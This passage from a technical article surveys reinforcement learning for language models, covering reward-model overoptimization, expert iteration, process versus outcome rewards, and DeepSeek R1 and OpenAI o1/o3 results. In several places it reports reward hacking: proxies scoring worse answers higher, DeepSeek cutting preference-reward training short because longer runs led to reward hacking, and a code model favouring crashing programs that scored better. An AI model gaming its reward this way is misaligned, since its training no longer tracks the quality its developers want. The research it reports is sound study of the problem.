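where a and b are fitted constants. The slope is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero at d* = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*. Beyond this point, more optimization makes the answers worse. The entire gain has gone at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the start, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, give this curve:

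| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | −0.87 |

As proxies got larger, a stayed nearly constant and b fell, so the peak was higher and came later. In the example, lowering b to 0.15 raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.55. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

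In one of the paper's samples, the proxy gave a higher score to a worse answer. The sample uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer kept from ten was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer kept from a hundred was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual questions are noisy, and the gold score on this one recovered at much larger n, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

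Two further results may help explain why RLHF added so little ability. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. A policy with 6 billion parameters also gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence because it covers only two policy sizes, but it suggests that a stronger model could not safely optimize the same reward model further than a weaker one.

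Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should postpone the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with the reward model retrained for each, adds b·d·log k to the gold score. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier trained two Reddit summarizers, one with comparisons collected throughout training and one with comparisons of only the original model's outputs. Labelers preferred the first 71% of the time.

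The exact formula may not hold for human raters, because the gold judge was a language model of the same family as the proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found the rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao's formula fitted the win rates in these methods, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it.

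### The value of following instructions

Exam averages understate what RLHF did for users, because an ability that appears only after a careful search for the right prompt is of little use to someone who types a plain request. Two of InstructGPT's developers each spent an hour looking for prompts that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best one they found, GPT-3 still lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons. It lost 85% without that prompt, and the improvement fits the view that GPT-3 already had much of the ability.

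Training on benchmark tasks was a poor substitute for human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The collections focus on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' use. InstructGPT also followed some instructions about code and in other languages, even though its fine-tuning data was over 96% English.

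Human feedback training took far less computation than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Developers have kept preference training in their recipes alongside newer rewards, including the recipes for DeepSeek's R1 and Olmo 3.

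## Why were gains in mathematics and coding modest until 2024?

A human rater may overlook a wrong answer that an automatic check would catch. By 2022 researchers were already using such checks to reward language models for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed tests. The models improved, but often by only about five percentage points over supervised fine-tuning, so a checkable reward was not enough to produce the large gains that came later.

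### Learning from correct answers

The simplest method is expert iteration, which repeats rejection fine-tuning in rounds. After each round, the improved model attempts the problems again, and its new correct solutions become the next training set.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. The prompts included a few worked examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. The model answered each training question once, and when it got one wrong, the team asked again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the reasoning that ended in a right answer, with the hints removed.

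Accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer without reasoning reached 5.8%. The final model was trained on only 28.7% of the GSM8K training problems, because GPT-J had not produced a correct solution to the rest. The hints accounted for only 0.5 percentage points of that 28.7%.

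Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used larger models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, and harder problems. One of their two training sets was MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems for training. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the team kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned the original model to maximize

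E[ r(x, y) log π_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from the previous round's model

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, the standard statistical procedure from which the method is derived. One step weights the old model's samples by their reward, and the other refits the model to the weighted samples. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls.

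With a reward of 1 or 0, the training target is the old model's distribution restricted to correct solutions. If the new model fit this target perfectly, one round would raise the success rate to 100% on every training problem with a correct sample. The method is therefore limited by the problems with no correct sample and by how well training on the solutions generalizes to new problems.

Accuracy on the MATH test rose by 5.9 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the larger. On introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points, respectively. Repeating the process helped a little, as the larger model reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem.

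Singh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on its own solutions worked better than fine-tuning it on human ones, in a comparison that used one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH problems. They suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

### Tests as a reward

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the policy gradient to programming. They trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on APPS, whose problems have about 21 tests on average. The reward was −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all.

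The advantage of a sampled program was its reward minus the reward for the program the model wrote when it always picked its most likely token. If that program did not compile (reward −1.0), a sampled program that ran but failed a test (reward −0.3) had an advantage of 0.7, so training made it more likely. The model could therefore learn even when it almost never solved a problem. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test results and adjusted how much each token counted in training.

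The gains were small. After supervised fine-tuning, CodeT5 solved 2.00% of the test problems with one attempt. Further training with both the supervised loss and reinforcement learning raised this to 2.20%, while further training with reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 1.64%, and with the supervised loss alone to 1.50%. The full system, which also repaired and rewrote programs after running them on example tests, reached 2.69%.

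Better pretraining data and a better pretraining objective had raised the score from 1.30% to 2.00%, more than three times the gain from reinforcement learning. The reward also led the trained model to write fewer programs that failed to compile but more that crashed, because a crash received a higher reward than a failure to compile.

### Rewarding the steps

A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. One of the paper's models had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

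A DeepMind team used GSM8K and a base model with 70 billion parameters to compare outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, with process supervision, which checks each step. They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model predicted, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model predicted whether all the steps so far were correct, and was trained on human judgments of 1,560 solutions.

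All the reinforcement learning was expert iteration, but the rules for choosing which solutions to imitate differed. The table shows the percentage of wrong final answers. For the last two columns, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team chose the answer with the most votes, counting all solutions equally or weighting them by a reward model's score.

| Training | One answer | Majority of 96 | Weighted vote of 96 |
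|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 54.3 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | 31.5 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| SFT, then final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| SFT, then outcome reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| SFT, then process reward model | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

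Process supervision had no clear advantage in final answers, but it did matter for the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had trained on final answers without SFT, even after selection by a reward model. Training on rewards from the outcome reward model reduced this to 5.5%, and SFT followed by training on rewards from the process reward model gave 3.8%. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to mark a step as wrong, and 22.8% if one was enough.

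A reward model trained only on outcomes improved the reasoning by a surprising amount. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. They think this is because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, since in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

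The table also shows that selecting among answers reduced errors more than reinforcement learning did. A weighted vote cut the SFT model's error rate from 41.1% to 14.1%. The lowest error rate from reinforcement learning with a single answer was 31.2%.

According to *VeriBound* (2026), Lightman and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a large set of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and showed that process reward models trained on it were significantly better than outcome reward models at selecting among a model's answers. They used the scores to select answers, not to train the model that produced them, so the result is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

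*Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) describes both uses of a process reward model. To select an answer, the model scores every step of each candidate, and the candidate with the highest average score is chosen. To train the solver, PPO uses a reward after every step instead of one at the end. Step labels don't have to come from people. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how to estimate a step's value by having the model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

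DeepSeek tried training with process reward models while developing R1, but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company's reasons were that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources. DeepSeek still found these models good at ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the computation. Uesato and colleagues reported no reward hacking, perhaps because they ran only five rounds, which left little time to exploit errors in the reward model.

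DeepSeek's other failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to look ahead in Go. The developers prompted the language model to tag its reasoning steps and searched for answers to the training questions, using a value model to estimate which partial solutions were promising. They trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle. Because the value model guides every step of the search, its mistakes affect the whole solution. DeepSeek struggled to train a sufficiently precise value model, and without one the cycle could not keep improving the language model.

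### Different algorithms, similar results

The choice of algorithm could also have limited the gains. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration, PPO and return-conditioned reinforcement learning on the same problems. In return-conditioned learning, the model trains on steps labeled good or bad, and developers then ask it for good ones. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after SFT on the GSM8K solutions.

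| Training | One answer, 7B | One answer, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| PPO, final answer | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |
| PPO, reward for matching reference steps | 43 | 50 | 71 | 81 |
| Return-conditioned | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |

The simplest method did best, but when models gave a single answer, the methods' scores differed by at most five points at 7 billion parameters and three at 13 billion. More detailed rewards did not help. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution worked slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer, probably because it discouraged other valid solutions.

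The rise in pass@96 at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence of new ability, because the baseline had lost some variety through long supervised training. After half as much SFT, the same model scored 36% with one answer but 76% on pass@96, almost the same as PPO's 77%. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already produce, whatever the algorithm or reward.

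The results without SFT complicate this conclusion. When the 13-billion-parameter model started from worked examples in its prompt, PPO raised its score from 3% to 41% with a single answer per problem, and from 27% to 82–83% when any one of many answers could be correct. SFT achieved about the same score on the second measure, but it needed human solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning could therefore replace much of the supervised training, but added little after it.

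DeepSeek obtained a gain of similar size with a much stronger model. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter programming model on text that included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They then applied SFT, followed by GRPO, which the paper introduced.

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After SFT | 82.9% | 46.8% |
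| After reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 51.7% |

The reinforcement learning problems were all in English, yet the score on CMATH, a Chinese test, also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. However, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority voting but not pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The model already solved these problems some of the time, and training made its correct answers more common.

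### Testing the possible causes

Four explanations for the modest gains are weak base models, too little training, small or easy problem sets, and short reasoning.

Weak base models held back the earliest work. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the process started with GPT-2, a smaller model, even on arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues report that essentially the same method gave an error rate of 89% with GPT-J and 23.5% with their own base model. The second figure comes from a majority vote over 96 answers, which exaggerates the difference, but with a single answer the error rate was still only 36.4%.

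The weakness of the starting models explains the later results less well. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after SFT added 6.1 points for Uesato's model when it trained on final answers, 5 for the larger Llama 2 with expert iteration, and 5.3 for DeepSeekMath, although their starting scores ranged from 48% to 83%. It did eliminate a larger share of DeepSeekMath's errors, about 31% compared with 10% for Llama 2. But DeepSeekMath already solved nearly half of the MATH test before reinforcement learning. If its training problems were about as hard, its average success rate was close to the level where the training signal is strongest.

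Too little training is the least convincing explanation on its own, because more steps on the same problems would probably have achieved little. In Havrilla's experiments, PPO reached its best scores after about 60,000 rollouts. DeepSeek used nearly 90 times as many for R1-Zero, but Havrilla and colleagues had trained until performance stopped improving. Expert iteration leveled off after two rounds when it followed SFT. In Singh's programming experiments, a second round lowered the test score.

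This suggests that the cause lay in the training problems themselves. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on those problems rise linearly with each round while test accuracy flattened, which is a sign of overfitting. The overfitting was worse on APPS, where they had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as in MATH. But the number of problems does not fully explain the modest gains. In a test with a single round on MATH, 1,000 problems gave a significant gain, and 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000. They ran each setting only once, so the small drop may be noise.

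The difficulty of the problems also mattered. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and a model that already solves 83% of them has few left to learn from. PaLM 2 found no correct solution to about a third of the MATH training problems, so those contributed nothing. The largest gains in Singh's study came on problems the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, as the p(1 − p) rule predicts.

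The models had also already seen many of the problems, because Uesato, Havrilla and Shao and their colleagues all ran reinforcement learning on problems from their SFT data. This may have limited the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found the same pattern in translation, where the reward added little on talks the model had already trained on and much more on new ones. The large gains without SFT fit this explanation, but a simpler one is that a base model has to learn the expected format before it can score well.

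Short reasoning is the hardest cause to assess, because none of these experiments varied it separately. Le and colleagues limited programs to 512 tokens, and Uesato and colleagues allowed at most 15 steps when training on the process reward model. In the other experiments, the models learned to write brief answers from worked examples and human solutions. On GSM8K, GPT-J used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time. When the numbers differed, it usually used fewer. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit such as checking an answer and starting over if the model almost never does it.

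Indirect evidence suggests that the models could have benefited from more computation per problem. Before Singh's training, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 44.0% on MATH with a majority vote over 64 answers, which is higher than the 41.9% it reached with one answer after training. For DeepSeekMath, a vote over 64 answers added 9.2 points on MATH, compared with 4.9 from reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect because voting combines many short solutions, whereas R1-Zero wrote single solutions that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. R1-Zero also had a stronger base model and a much longer training run, so comparing it with these earlier studies cannot show how much the longer reasoning contributed.

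## When did the large gains appear?

Models with gains far above five points came out between September 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in January, and OpenAI released o3 in April. All of these models write a long chain of thought before answering, and their developers credit reinforcement learning with making the chain of thought effective.

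The table lists the main published changes. AIME figures are pass@1 scores on the 2024 contest. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and gives competitors chess-style ratings.

| Model | Starting model | Reported change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (September 2024) | Not disclosed | AIME: 9.3% (GPT-4o) to 79.2%. Codeforces: 808 (GPT-4o) to 1673 | Much longer answers; training to run code |
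| R1-Zero (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME: 15.6% to 77.9% | Much longer answers |
| R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME: 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) to 79.8% | Longer answers; two rounds of SFT; preference rewards |
| Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | A Moonshot AI model for text and images | Gains in mathematics and programming | Longer contexts; a revised training algorithm |
| o3 (April 2025) | Not disclosed | Codeforces: 1673 (o1) to 2724 | Much more training compute |

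Only the R1-Zero row compares a model with itself before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without long reasoning, but OpenAI did not say whether o1 started from it.

The Codeforces ratings come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), and the AIME scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*. Ratings from different sources are hard to compare. DeepSeek, relying on OpenAI's published results, lists the December 2024 version of o1 at 2061, far above the 1673 that OpenAI's paper gives for o1 on the site's harder Division 1 contests.

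Moonshot AI also supported this dating when it wrote in its January 2025 paper on Kimi k1.5 that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. The company considered long contexts and better policy optimization the key ingredients of its own model. Three companies reported large gains within five months, so a fluke is unlikely, although DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published after o1 had shown that such gains were possible.

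The gains were uneven from the start. OpenAI's o1 improved greatly on AIME and programming contests, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes its scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as only modest.

### Work before the releases

These are public release dates, and the laboratories had started earlier. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview with three OpenAI researchers, describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

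A paper OpenAI published in February 2025 shows that o1 existed before its announcement. OpenAI took an o1 checkpoint, continued reinforcement learning on programming problems, and entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students held in early September. The paper also includes results for early checkpoints of o3, which was released two months after the paper.

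DeepSeek describes earlier attempts without dating them. It first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Larger models, with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, improved substantially. DeepSeek also mentions an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. This could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out, or only that the starting model was older than o1.

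The final R1-Zero run took only about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, so it could have fit between the releases of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero, the variant trained without SFT, is the clearest public case because DeepSeek named the base model and described the training in detail. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

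DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems for training, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. It left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also lists 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, which brings the total to 88,000. The reported training length implies a larger set. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek calls this 1.6 passes through the data, which would make the set about 208,000 questions. R1-Zero may therefore have trained on a larger collection than the one listed.

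DeepSeek gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for keeping the reasoning inside the required tags. The prompt included no advice on how to reason, so that DeepSeek could observe what the model learned by itself.

The rise in AIME pass@1 from 15.6% to 77.9% is equivalent to solving about 23 of the year's 30 problems instead of about 5. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Gains on MATH, the competition problems used in earlier studies, depended on difficulty. The model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it improved from about 55% to 90% during training.

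R1-Zero started from a stronger model than earlier experiments had. It began at 55% on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, while DeepSeekMath had scored 51.7% on the whole test even after reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore regularly produced correct solutions that training could reinforce.

The chain of thought grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward directly favored length. DeepSeek counted words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. On one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps.

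The word counts show that the model's way of answering changed without human examples of long reasoning in post-training. DeepSeek presents this as the model discovering how to reflect, but the counts don't establish that, because a model can write "wait" without finding an error.

When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, both accuracy and answer length jumped. Some of the final score therefore depended on allowing longer answers, not only on more training updates.

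R1-Zero's improvement was also narrow. The table compares R1-Zero with its base model and with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built from the same base. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

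| Benchmark | Base | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | n/a | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | n/a | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | n/a | 1134 | 1444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | n/a | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | n/a | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |

R1-Zero was far ahead of V3 in contest mathematics, about equal on software problems, and much worse at editing code and following instructions. On IF-Eval it scored below the base model. The base model's 15.6% on AIME is a low baseline, since a different kind of post-training had raised the same base to 39.2% in V3. R1-Zero scored about 62 points above the base model on AIME, but about 39 points above V3.

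### What R1's stages added

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. The next table shows R1 at each of its four stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL (R1) |
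|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

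The first SFT stage used a few thousand examples. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct, readable ones, and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. The resulting model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples.

Even so, 59.0% was 43 points above the base model. Imitating a few thousand long solutions was enough to match most of R1-Zero's gain, but those solutions came from a model already trained with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

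In the second stage, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping the chain of thought in the language of the question. This raised the model's AIME score by 15 points and its CNMO score by 16, while its IF-Eval score barely changed. This before-and-after comparison is the best measure of what reinforcement learning added within R1, because the model could already write long, readable solutions before this stage.

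DeepSeek then used this improved model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. Without any reinforcement learning of its own, the new model scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly higher than the model that had written its reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning had found and refined the solutions, but another model could learn them by imitation alone. DeepSeek used the same examples to train several smaller models.

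The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning problems with general requests. It used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The largest improvement was 25 points on AlpacaEval. AIME improved only marginally. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage, although DeepSeek calls the gains in both mathematics and code marginal.

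R1 still scored below R1-Zero on some benchmarks, by nine points on CNMO and four on GPQA Diamond. The language reward may not explain these gaps, because in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model it left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores only slightly.

This training took little computation by the standards of large models. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero cost $202,000 and that the total, including R1 and the creation of its SFT data, was $294,000. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model.

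### General training and hand-built strategies

OpenAI's programming paper compares reinforcement learning with designing a strategy for a particular contest. DeepMind's AlphaCode had sampled up to a million programs per problem and used hand-written rules to choose ten to submit.

The o1-ioi system combined both approaches. IOI problems consist of subtasks worth separate points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, the system sampled 10,000 programs and ran them on 256 model-generated test inputs. It grouped programs with identical outputs, ranked the groups using a learned score and test results, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

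In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random solutions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy for choosing submissions added almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could often write good solutions that the strategy did not reliably select.

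An o3 checkpoint later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each, without having the problems divided into subtasks. During reinforcement learning, o3 had also learned on its own to check its solutions. It would write a slow program that was easy to get right, then compare that program's outputs on small inputs with those of its faster solution.

The Codeforces ratings break the progress into smaller steps.

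| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 |

Starting from o1, extra reinforcement learning on programming added 134 points, and the hand-built strategy added another 407, about three times as much. Then o3, without the strategy, scored 510 points higher than o1 with both additions.

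The experiment does not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning removed the need for hand-built strategies. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1 and did not disclose what else differed, so it compared two generations of models as well as two approaches. The o3 checkpoint used for the IOI test was also trained on newer data. OpenAI still used a selection rule with o3, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

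Hand-built strategies can still add to what a model has learned, especially when the model alone falls short. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines large-scale sampling, grouping by output, ranking and a submission schedule, much as o1-ioi did. Using gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, the system reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025.

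The improvement extended beyond contest problems. On 65 software projects from the HackerRank Astra benchmark, which has no public tests to help choose among candidate solutions, o1-preview's pass@1 was about 10 points higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 added another 3 to reach 63.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. Each model had up to five tries to produce a patch, so these SWE-bench scores are not directly comparable with results from a single attempt.

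### The limits of attribution

The evidence that reinforcement learning improved o1 and o3 comes largely from OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* shows o1's AIME accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. OpenAI did not publish the starting model, the training problems, the rewards or the amount of compute, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment or vary one part at a time. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for computation per answer, so the comparisons with GPT-4o changed both the training and the amount of computation per answer.

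DeepSeek's comparisons with GPT-4o have the same complication. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

Memorized test problems are a less likely explanation for most of R1's gain. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical pretraining data because they shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or solution, and it took its math problems for reinforcement learning from contests held before 2023. DeepSeek admits that this filter misses paraphrases. But on the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

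The base model's pretraining is harder to discount. DeepSeek says the data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic text. However, some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. It adds that the mathematical and programming text exposed the model to a large amount of worked reasoning, which enabled it to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So although R1-Zero had no SFT on human reasoning, its pretraining data included a great deal of reasoning by people and other models.

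R1-Zero's base model is unlikely to have learned from o1 itself, since its knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1's announcement. Qwen2-Math-7B also predates o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the developers' own instruction-tuned version. Copying o1-style reasoning from the web therefore cannot explain all such gains, though an improvement of about 14 points in a small mathematics model is much smaller than R1-Zero's 62-point improvement.

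## Which algorithms and engineering changes mattered?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, a modification of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method used to train InstructGPT. GRPO had added about five points to DeepSeekMath's score a year earlier, so it can't alone explain R1-Zero's much larger gain. But algorithms differ in how much hardware they need and how long they can run before training breaks down.

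### PPO

The plain policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the current weights, but developers usually make several updates from each batch. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

w_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and π_old is the policy that wrote the rollout. With A_t as the token's advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

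min( w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where the clip function holds the ratio between its two limits. With the usual ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. One batch can therefore move the policy only so far.

The advantage depends on a value model, a second network that is usually about as large as the policy. Before each token, it predicts the final reward from the text so far. Let V_t be that prediction and let δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, with the actual reward r replacing V_{t+1} at the last token. Without discounting, PPO computes

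A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the value model's intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves A_t = r − V_t, the actual reward minus the expected one. At λ = 0.95, the weight on the actual reward falls by 5% with each token of distance from the end. It is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, so for nearly all of a long solution the training signal comes mainly from the value model's predictions.

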